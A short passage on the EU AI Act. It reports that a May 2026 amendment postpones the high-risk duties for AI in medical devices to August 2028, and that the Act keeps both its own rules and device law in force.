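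These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to amend the Act, and according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the agreed text postpones the duties for high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that the enacted law also uses the 2028 date. For stand-alone high-risk systems in other fields, which the Act lists separately, the duties apply from 2 December 2027.

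The agreement keeps medical technologies under the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well as the EU's medical device rules. The industry body MedTech Europe (2026) had wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements solely through the device rules. According to Taylor Wessing, the European Commission will be able to limit duplication by restricting specific AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones.
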